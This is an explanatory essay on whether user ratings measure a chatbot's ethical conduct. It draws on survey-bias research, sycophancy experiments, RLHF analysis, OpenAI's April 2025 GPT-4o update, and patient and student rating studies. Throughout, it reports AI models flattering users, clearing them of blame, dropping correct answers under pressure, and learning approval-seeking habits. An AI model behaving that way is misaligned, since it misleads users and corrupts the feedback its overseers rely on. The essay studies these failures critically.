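The 0.8 in this example is invented, but researchers have measured the effect in political surveys. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), asked people whether claims from the 2016 American election were true. They randomly gave each person either a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its denial. The habit of agreeing made some conspiracy beliefs look more than 50% more common than they were.

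On average, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept a claim than to reject its denial. If this tendency to agree is equally strong for claims and denials, a survey made up entirely of claims would overstate belief by half that gap, or about 7 points.

The size of the gap depended heavily on who was in the sample. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* reports a repeat of the experiment on two survey panels. The gap was about 12 points on the platform Hill and Roberts had used but only 5 on a panel with better-quality respondents. On the original platform, the bias seemed to be worst among people who said they had postgraduate degrees. This pattern disappeared on the better panel, so it probably came from careless respondents and people lying about their education. Attention checks reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

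Unlike these questions, questions about a chatbot's character usually have no right answer, so the bias might be larger when people rate chatbots. Malle and Ullman's eight moral trust items aren't agree-or-disagree statements, but they all describe good qualities, so a habit of choosing high numbers would also raise the score.

Letting respondents avoid a definite answer may help less than expected. On the better panel, the effect of wording was strongest when respondents could answer "Not sure". An option like Malle and Ullman's "Does Not Fit" is still worth including, but it doesn't replace reversed items.

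### Who answers at all

Most chatbot users don't leave ratings, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose that 6,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are pleased with it and 4,000 are not. If 5% of the pleased users leave a rating and only 2% of the others do, the developer gets 300 favourable ratings and 80 unfavourable ones, and reports 79% approval even though only 60% of users are pleased.

If unhappy users are the ones more likely to leave a rating, with the same two percentages swapped, approval falls to 37.5%. Voluntary feedback can therefore make a system look worse than it is. We can't tell from the 380 ratings alone whether they overstate or understate approval, because 9,620 users left no rating. Depending on what those users think, the true figure could be anything from 3% to 99%. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the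 ratings.

If unhappy users leave, a survey of the remaining users will overstate how satisfied people are with the system. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and would give it an average rating of 5.0. The 200 least satisfied, who would each give it a 2, then stop using it. The average among the remaining 800 is 5.75. A developer who surveys current users every month would see the score go up, although the chatbot hasn't improved.

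This matters especially for ethics because bad conduct can drive users away. Someone who catches a chatbot lying about a refund may close their account and never see the satisfaction survey.

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing users at random, including former users, and trying hard to reach them, though some still won't answer. Researchers can also pay people to try a system and rate it, so nearly everyone who starts will finish. But paid participants have chosen to take surveys for money, and their standing depends on researchers approving their work. Woodley and colleagues, for example, accepted only people whose earlier work had an approval rate above 99%. Participants like these may react differently from someone who really needs advice about a debt or a divorce.

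### When the bias is the same for every system

A bias that raises every system's score by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons. If two chatbots deserve 4.0 and 4.6 and the habit of agreeing adds 0.8 to both, they score 4.8 and 5.4, and the difference is still 0.6. A developer who only wants to know which version users prefer can often ignore such a bias. The habit of agreeing has no effect in a side-by-side vote, because nobody can agree with both options.

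The score itself is still wrong, which matters if a company advertises that its chatbot got 5.4 out of 7 for integrity. An equal bias can also distort a comparison near the top of the scale. If the bias adds 0.8 points, two chatbots that deserve 5.0 and 6.5 would score 5.8 and the maximum of 7.0, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2.

Each of these biases can also favour one system, depending on how the researchers run the study.

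| Bias | Similar for every system if | Favours one system if |
|---|---|---|
| Demand characteristics | the same neutral instructions introduce them all | the researchers call one "moral" or say they built it |
| Politeness | a separate form collects all the ratings | only one system asks for its own rating |
| Acquiescence | the same people answer the same items about each | one system's raters are more careless |
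| Who answers | the same random sample of people tries each | unhappy users can leave one system but not the other |

A chatbot that employees have to use at work may score lower than one that people choose for themselves, even if the two behave identically, because the unhappy employees are still there to answer the survey.

### What the remedies can fix

Reversed items correct only for the habit of agreeing. A user who wants to please the researcher will agree that the chatbot is honest and disagree that it is dishonest. If the true opinion is 4.0 and the wish to please shifts each answer by 0.8, the user answers 4.8 to the favourable items and 3.2 to the reversed ones. The researcher recodes 3.2 as 4.8, and the average stays at 4.8. Reversed items also fail to correct for politeness and the halo effect, because these too depend on what the item means.

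Researchers can weaken demand characteristics by describing the study neutrally, for example by inviting people to "try a computer program and give your opinion", and by mixing the moral questions with others about speed and clarity. But participants will still see a question about integrity and may guess why it is there. Orne thought no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, because people who know a study has a purpose will always form some idea of what it is.

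Asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about can help, but Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants who guess the purpose may keep quiet so that the researcher can use their answers, and the researcher has little reason to press them. He recommended starting with open questions and not accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

Blinding is a stronger safeguard. Neither the raters nor the person running the session should know which system is being used or who made it. This prevents researchers from favouring their own system, even by accident. Blinding fails if people can recognise the system anyway, as participants in the Moral Turing Test often recognised GPT-4's passages. Orne noted the same problem in drug trials, where patients can tell they are on the placebo because they don't have the side effects that others on the ward complain about.

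Orne also suggested a check that would suit the robot study. Researchers show a separate group the advert and the questionnaire and describe the demonstration, but never let them meet the robot. This group fills in the questionnaire as if they had met it. If their ratings are about the same as the real participants', the robot's behaviour may have had little to do with its score. Orne called this an approximation, not a proof, because the separate group might have correctly predicted how a good robot would behave.

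Researchers can test more directly whether behaviour affects the ratings by adding a deliberately flawed robot. It has the same voice, manners and introduction as the first, but it breaks a promise to the participant or lies about something the participant can check. Each participant meets only one of the robots. If the good robot scores 5.8 for integrity and the flawed one 5.6, most of the good robot's score came from something other than its integrity. Researchers can conclude this without knowing which bias was responsible.

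If the flawed robot scores 2.5, people clearly respond to that kind of misconduct when they see it. But they might miss a subtler lie, and the comparison can't show how they would respond to faults the researchers didn't build in. The researchers also have to decide what counts as a flaw. Breaking a promise is an easy choice because almost everyone dislikes it, but raters enjoy some faults, such as flattery.

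## Do people approve more of an AI that behaves worse?

User ratings are a poor way to detect flattery, because the person giving the rating is the one being flattered. Several research teams have made chatbots more or less sycophantic and asked users to rate them. Users often preferred the more sycophantic chatbots, though not by much and not in every comparison.

### How often models side with the user

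Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first used three sets of messages to measure how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse something a user has done or plans to do.

The first set had 3,027 requests for advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The Decoder reported the study's overall figure, that models validate users "49 percent more often" than people do. Readers could take this to mean a rise from 39% to 58%, a much smaller gap.

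The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared about half. The result shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but the first set is better evidence that they favour the user.

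The third set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. On average, the models endorsed 47% of them.

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, these percentages leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. Most replies were left out for this reason. A typical model gave clear replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the unclear replies in various ways. They tested the models in 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

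### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. The second experiment, with 801 people, used the same conflicts but told some participants that a person had written the reply.

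In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points. Moral trust is scored from 0 to 7, and the other measures are scored from 1 to 7.

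| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, source labelled | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and reported 6 to 9% more moral trust in the AI.

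Moral trust concerns qualities like integrity, so participants were judging more than whether they enjoyed the conversation. They also called the model "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether or not it had agreed with them. Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is because the models seldom say outright that the user is right. For example, when one user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

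In the first experiment, some replies had a warm, friendly style and others a machine-like one. The estimates imply that sycophancy raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the style was machine-like but hardly at all when it was warm. Perhaps people can accept criticism as honest when it sounds like a friend's. This difference is only just statistically significant, but if it is real, a chatbot doesn't always have to choose between honesty and approval.

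### The same words from a person

In the experiment with labelled sources, an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought a person had written them gave ratings 1.09 points higher for moral trust and 0.64 points higher for quality.

The label therefore affected moral trust at least as much as the advice did, since switching from critical to sycophantic replies added only 0.68 points. (The two estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be equal.) A measure of the adviser's behavior should not change when the words stay the same. If people give higher scores because they expect more integrity from a person than from a machine, the scores partly reflect that expectation rather than the reply, even if the expectation is sensible.

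Labelling a reply as written by an AI made no detectable difference to how much it influenced people. They trusted the reply less when they knew an AI had written it, but a sycophantic reply still made them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. So a low trust score doesn't show that users are safe from bad advice.

### Is Reddit a fair judge?

Cheng and colleagues judge the models' conduct partly by the verdicts of Reddit users, which are also a form of approval. A reader could fairly question whether popular opinion is any better evidence that a chatbot is unethical than that it is ethical.

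Part of the answer is that the judges were not involved in the quarrels. A Reddit user can be prejudiced or careless, but gains nothing from clearing a stranger, while the person in the quarrel gains from being cleared. Their sources of error differ enough, in the way Campbell and Fiske wanted measures to differ, that one judgment can serve as a rough check on the other.

Shaoshuai Meng questioned the study's method and interpretation in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single group of people is the perfect comparison, because users treat a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They chose judges with no personal stake because many people expect AI to be neutral. Judgements from paid crowdworkers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the user's close friends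 would have been more or less lenient.

The effect on willingness to repair a conflict also doesn't depend on anyone's rating of the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the version caused the difference in how ready they were to apologise. This doesn't show whether they owed an apology. The forum's verdict gave some indication for the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real conflicts that people brought to the live chat. Some of those people were surely in the right, and the critical chatbot still told them they were wrong.

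In the live chat, both versions of the chatbot had a fixed verdict before they heard any facts, which is a serious fault in an adviser. Users rated the version that sided with them higher for integrity, but this doesn't show that they preferred the one that was mistaken about their case.

### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. Their participants may therefore have been punishing the chatbot that condemned them rather than rewarding the one that flattered them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version of GPT-4o in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They gave every version the same instructions about tone and style, and also had the neutral version revise its replies to remove anything that affirmed the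 user.

In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily have been due to chance. So flattery raised some ratings even compared with a neutral version, but people didn't think it made the advice more informative.

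Another 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled versions of the AI, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Users can evidently tell these qualities apart when asked, but a developer who records only their votes doesn't learn the reasons for them.

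Ibrahim and colleagues also report a result that casts some doubt on the earlier study by Cheng and colleagues. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but their critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise, in addition to the sycophantic one making them less willing.

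Harm may also appear too slowly to be seen in one conversation. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did, session after session. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). The difference is small, but conversation ratings would not have measured it, because it concerned users' friends and families rather than the chatbot.

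### The most accurate assistant got the lowest marks

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both how an assistant behaved and what people thought of it. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to adopt three personas. The "objective" one put accuracy before agreement, the "soft-sycophantic" one was supportive but could still gently criticise, and the "hard-sycophantic" one agreed even if that meant sacrificing accuracy. They also tested a baseline with no special instructions.

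In one test, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions and pushing a wrong or alternative answer. In another, the model judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side's point of view, and the researchers counted how often it told both people they weren't at fault. The last two columns of the table show how far each persona's ratings were above the objective persona's. These ratings come from a separate study, in which 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the personas and rated it out of five.

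| Persona | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. All four personas knew about the same amount, but they differed widely in whether they stuck to what they knew.

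The two-sided test helps with the worry about Reddit because its result doesn't depend on who was really to blame. Clearing both people isn't always a mistake, since some quarrels are nobody's fault. But the personas all judged the same quarrels, so the rise from 19% to 63% must come from their instructions.

If users' ratings had decided which persona to release, they would have ruled out the objective persona, which was the most accurate. It got significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than any of the others, and its average trust rating was 3.73, significantly below the baseline's 4.26.

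Participants did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, so the study doesn't show that people like an assistant more the worse it behaves. The baseline already agreed with users a good deal, so ratings may have had little room to rise. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could also have missed a small difference.

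The nearly flat ratings between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona are also a problem, because accuracy under pressure fell by 51 percentage points between the two. The participants couldn't have known about this drop, since they were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, and not the factual questions in the test, so they weren't choosing falsehood over truth.

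Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed with users. The objective persona may have sounded cold, although they had told it to remain respectful. If it was a little rude, it deserved its low marks for respect, and an assistant that disagreed more kindly might have stayed as accurate and regained users' approval. Separating the effects of tone and agreement would take an experiment that varies each independently.

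The sycophantic personas also did no detectable harm to people's work. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

### What real users give a thumbs-up

Outside the laboratory, people bring real problems to chatbots and choose whether to leave a rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values. For example, a user might have the chatbot script every message to a romantic partner and send them unchanged.

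Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below average if users had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, but above average if they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

So users seem to mark a chatbot down for harm only when they notice it. The evidence is observational, though. The classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

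Some users do notice sycophancy, and many of them hate it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions about ChatGPT. One user tested it with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots. But people dealing with trauma or isolation sometimes wanted the affirmation and said it helped. The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to flattery, so the sample can't be used to estimate what proportion of users would notice sycophancy.

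### When approval becomes the target

Developers don't only measure approval. They also select and train models to get more of it, which can make the ratings a worse guide than they were at the start. A simple formula shows why:

score = conduct + appeal

A user's approval rating combines conduct, which reflects how well the model behaves, with appeal, which reflects everything else users like, such as charm and agreement. The developer sees only the combined rating.

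Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the sum of points for conduct and points for appeal. In this invented example, the two are unrelated and normally distributed across versions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for conduct and 1 for appeal. On average, the winner will score 2.8 points more than a typical version, with about 0.56 points coming from better conduct and 2.24 from greater appeal. Appeal contributes four times as much because its variance is four times as large.

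Appeal will often vary more than ethical behavior because it is easier to change. Adding a compliment to the start of a reply takes only a few words, while getting a model to keep a correct answer under pressure, or to consider people outside the conversation, can take a lot of work.

In this example, selecting for approval still improves conduct a little. Selection is more dangerous when a model gains appeal by behaving worse, for example by telling users that a quarrel wasn't their fault. If conduct and appeal have a correlation of −0.7, the winner scores 1.86 points above a typical version, but its appeal is 2.20 points higher and its conduct is 0.34 points lower. With these standard deviations, conduct gets worse whenever the correlation is below −0.5, but the developer sees a better score whether conduct improves or worsens.

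Training works in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of this process, in which training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

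new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

*β* measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If a model agrees with a user's false belief in half its replies and corrects it in the rest, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting, then training with *β* = 1 raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 73%. With *β* = 2, it reaches 88%. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 7% with *β* = 2, so it is harder to make a model agree with false beliefs if it rarely did so before training.

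Shapira and colleagues stress that the training amplifies a preference for agreement already present in the people who compared the replies. In their computational experiments, rewards often favoured either agreement or correction, and the model's behaviour drifted in the favoured direction. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. This looks sensible, but to apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to recognise false beliefs that doesn't rely on what users like.

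### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of this problem is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

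Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had only a few people's doubts to weigh against the good results, and it chose to release the model.

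The update reached users on April 24 and 25. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

User approval helped push the model towards sycophancy, and the A/B tests then failed to catch the problem. This isn't surprising, since the tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence than the ratings, because the testers knew how the model was supposed to behave.

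The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, though, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also monitored user feedback, among other things, in the days before it withdrew the update. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

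In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but not if they never tire of it or if it harms someone else. OpenAI also began treating bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the A/B tests look good, which is more promising.

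### Other attempts to train on approval

Researchers had already seen signs of the problem in an experiment with Claude 2. Optimising it more strongly against a model of human preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy, though not all, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a review of this work.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions" from its users. Messages that had earned these reactions in the past often contained friendly farewells. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with aggressive training, which also led the model to sometimes say goodbye over and over. Farewells are harmless, but the model had learned to add something that tends to accompany approval without making a reply more deserving of it.

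*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with thumbs-up data from chatbots in everyday use. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night. They seldom gave one when it asked a clarifying question, even if the question led to a better answer later. A model that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long replies over useful questions. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training target and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

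Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one experiment from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, AI judges scored replies against written criteria such as supportiveness and courtesy. When the criteria described these values in terms of validation, deference and less correction, training could make the AI measurably more sycophantic. The paper doesn't claim that all training for kindness has this effect, and the wording of the criteria seems to matter a great deal.

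There is also evidence that a target broader than user approval can limit the damage. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite the kinds of harm they were studying. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was harmful. The preference model didn't show the apparent preference for harmful replies found in users' raw thumbs-up data, but it didn't reliably select against them either.

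## How much should a high rating change our minds?

A high rating is evidence that a system is ethical only if ethical systems get high ratings more often than unethical ones do. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often, is the probability of a high rating if the system is ethical divided by the probability of one if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means the rating is no evidence either way, and a ratio far above 1 would justify a large change of mind.

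### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think there is a 0.5 probability that a chatbot meets a certain ethical standard, such as never deceiving anyone to make a sale. Most users like most chatbots, so a chatbot that meets the standard has a 0.8 probability of a high average rating, and one that fails it has a 0.6 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

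Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a belief in response to evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.5 is the same as odds of 1 to 1. A high rating raises the odds to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 0.57. A low rating has a probability of 0.2 if the chatbot meets the standard and 0.4 if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, which lowers the probability that the chatbot meets the standard from 0.5 to 0.33.

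Now suppose the developer trained the chatbot to win ratings, as OpenAI partly did with the GPT-4o update. Almost any chatbot trained this way will score well, whether or not it behaves ethically, so the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.93. A high rating then raises our belief that the chatbot behaves ethically from 0.5 to only about 0.505.

Each additional high rating adds less evidence than the one before, because users share biases, such as a liking for charm. After nine high ratings, the tenth has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the ratings were independent, ten of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise our belief from 0.5 to 0.95.

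### When a low rating is stronger evidence

In the first case, a high rating raised our belief by 0.07 and a low one cut it by 0.17. The low rating had more effect because the less likely result has to move us further. Before we see the rating, the probability is 0.7 that it will be high and 0.3 that it will be low. The average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by those probabilities, has to equal the belief we started with (0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.5). Otherwise we could predict which way we would change our minds, and should have changed them already.

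When raters are harsh, the pattern reverses, and a high rating changes our belief more than a low one. Suppose they give high ratings to only 40% of chatbots that meet the standard and 20% of those that fail it. If we start with a belief of 0.5 that a chatbot meets the standard, a high rating raises it to 0.67 and a low one lowers it only to 0.43.

Low ratings can also be misleading. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to backdate an invoice. A chatbot that meets the standard refuses, and the annoyed user gives it a low rating 70% of the time. A chatbot that fails the standard writes the invoice and gets a low rating only 20% of the time. In this situation, a low rating should make us more confident that the chatbot meets the standard.

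| Invented case | Chance of a high rating if it meets the standard | Chance if it fails | Belief after a high rating | Belief after a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Trained to win ratings | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.505 | 0.42 |
| Harsh raters | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Asked to backdate an invoice | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

A developer who sees only a thumbs-down can't tell which row applies, but can often find out by reading the conversation or asking the user for a reason.

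Nobody knows the real probabilities for chatbots. But hospitals and universities have collected ratings for decades, and researchers have compared those ratings with what happened to the patients and students.

### Satisfied patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults. Patients answered four questions about how often doctors and other staff had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and also gave an overall mark from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for things like age, income, insurance and existing illness.

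In the following year, the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied were 26% more likely to die over that period, with a plausible range of 5% to 53%.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and sometimes do harm. If so, these doctors resemble a sycophantic chatbot. But the study was observational, and Friedberg, Safran and Schneider replied in *Satisfied to Death* (2012) that its methods might have produced a spurious result.

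Xu and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it couldn't, and found that satisfaction was significantly associated only with deaths that care couldn't have prevented. This suggests that the satisfied patients were different to begin with, not that their doctors had harmed them. The evidence isn't conclusive. Slides from UCLA show that patients in the two middle quarters for satisfaction had estimated risks of preventable death 27% and 28% higher than the least satisfied quarter, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

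Several of the original researchers tested the link between satisfaction and death again with 92,952 people. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, found no link within the two-year survey period when they adjusted only for age, sex, income and similar factors. When they also adjusted for self-rated health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. The link appeared only in women. Doctors who overtreat patients to please them would presumably do so with men too, so some difference between the patients probably explains the link.

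Some people may give generous marks to everything, including their own health. The most satisfied patients were more likely to call their health excellent (26%, against 17% of the rest). If some of them were sicker than they said, adjusting for self-reported health would make satisfaction look dangerous when it wasn't.

Other research is more favorable to patient ratings. In *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a 2014 literature review, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues found that patients who report better experiences are more likely to follow recommended treatment and tend to have better clinical outcomes. Hospitals with better patient experiences also tend to be safer. According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of earlier studies, Boulding and colleagues found that satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning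 was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. Patients know whether anyone explained which pills to take at home, and confusion about this can put them back in hospital, so it makes sense that their ratings would be informative here.

*Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study by Tsai and colleagues, in which major surgery at highly rated hospitals cost Medicare, the American public insurer, $2,698 less on average. Much of the saving came from fewer readmissions and less care after discharge, which suggests better care, though a lower bill doesn't prove it. Tsai and colleagues' comparison of hospitals is a closer parallel to chatbot ratings than Fenton and colleagues' comparison of patients, because cheerful and gloomy patients largely cancel out when each hospital has plenty of both.

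Patient satisfaction therefore seems to be some evidence of good care, at least for the parts of care that patients experience. The mortality studies give a hospital good reason not to treat high satisfaction as proof that its treatments work, though they don't show that pleasing patients causes deaths.

### Popular teachers

Universities offer a cleaner test because large courses often have several sections, each with a different teacher but the same syllabus and exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such comparisons and found a correlation of 0.43 between the two. Later authors often cited this as proof that student ratings work.

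*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) gathered 97 comparisons and found that the small ones had inflated the average. Two early studies with only five sections each had correlations of 0.89 and −0.80, while the largest, with 190 sections, had a correlation of 0.04. A study of five sections needs a very large correlation to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Some studies also didn't account for certain sections having abler students from the start.

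The table gives the main estimates. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a section with above-average ratings also had above-average exam results, assuming both are normally distributed.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance of above-average results |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's 1981 review | 0.43 | 64% |
| All 97 comparisons | 0.23 | 57% |
| All 97, corrected for the effect of small studies | 0.12 | 54% |
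| The 34 that allowed for students' earlier ability, with the same correction | −0.06 | 48% |

The second row matches the 0.57 in the invented chatbot example by coincidence. The last estimate could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.07. Even at Cohen's figure, which is almost certainly too high, more than a third of the better-liked sections would have below-average results.

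A post on downes.ca objects that failing to find a correlation doesn't show there is none, and that the researchers never defined learning. The first point is right in general, but the margin of error here is narrow enough to exclude anything like Cohen's figure. Uttl and colleagues did include only studies with objective measures of learning, such as a common exam, though these measures may miss what a good teacher does for a student's curiosity or confidence.

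Berk (2018), in *Start Spreading the News*, objects that the validity of student ratings doesn't depend on their relationship to learning. He thinks isolating the teacher's contribution to a student's achievement is nearly impossible. He also cites a respectable correlation of 0.50 between student ratings and those of trained outside observers. On this view, ratings measure teaching quality, and exams are a poor check on it. This may be true, but a university that accepts it can no longer cite high ratings as evidence that its students are learning more.

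Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, also defend student ratings, though they work for the IDEA Center, which produces rating forms, and so have an interest in the answer. In one study they cite, students in a college course rated their own progress on 12 learning objectives, of which the instructor had marked two as relevant. Their ratings on the relevant objectives correlated positively with their scores on four of the five exams, while their ratings on the others barely correlated with exam performance. The study covered a single course, so it can't show that better teachers get higher ratings, but it does suggest that people answer specific questions about their own experience more accurately than critics of ratings might expect.

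### The case for asking users

Users know some things about a chatbot's conduct better than experts do. A woman who asks for help with a eulogy and gets a lecture on the stages of grief knows that the chatbot has failed her, even if an outside reviewer would find the lecture accurate and compassionate. Users also notice condescension, and they know local manners. Calling an elderly man by his first name is friendly in some places and rude in others, and a developer on another continent may not know which it is where the user lives. Serving people's interests and treating them with respect are part of ethical conduct, so on these matters a rating can have a likelihood ratio well above 1.

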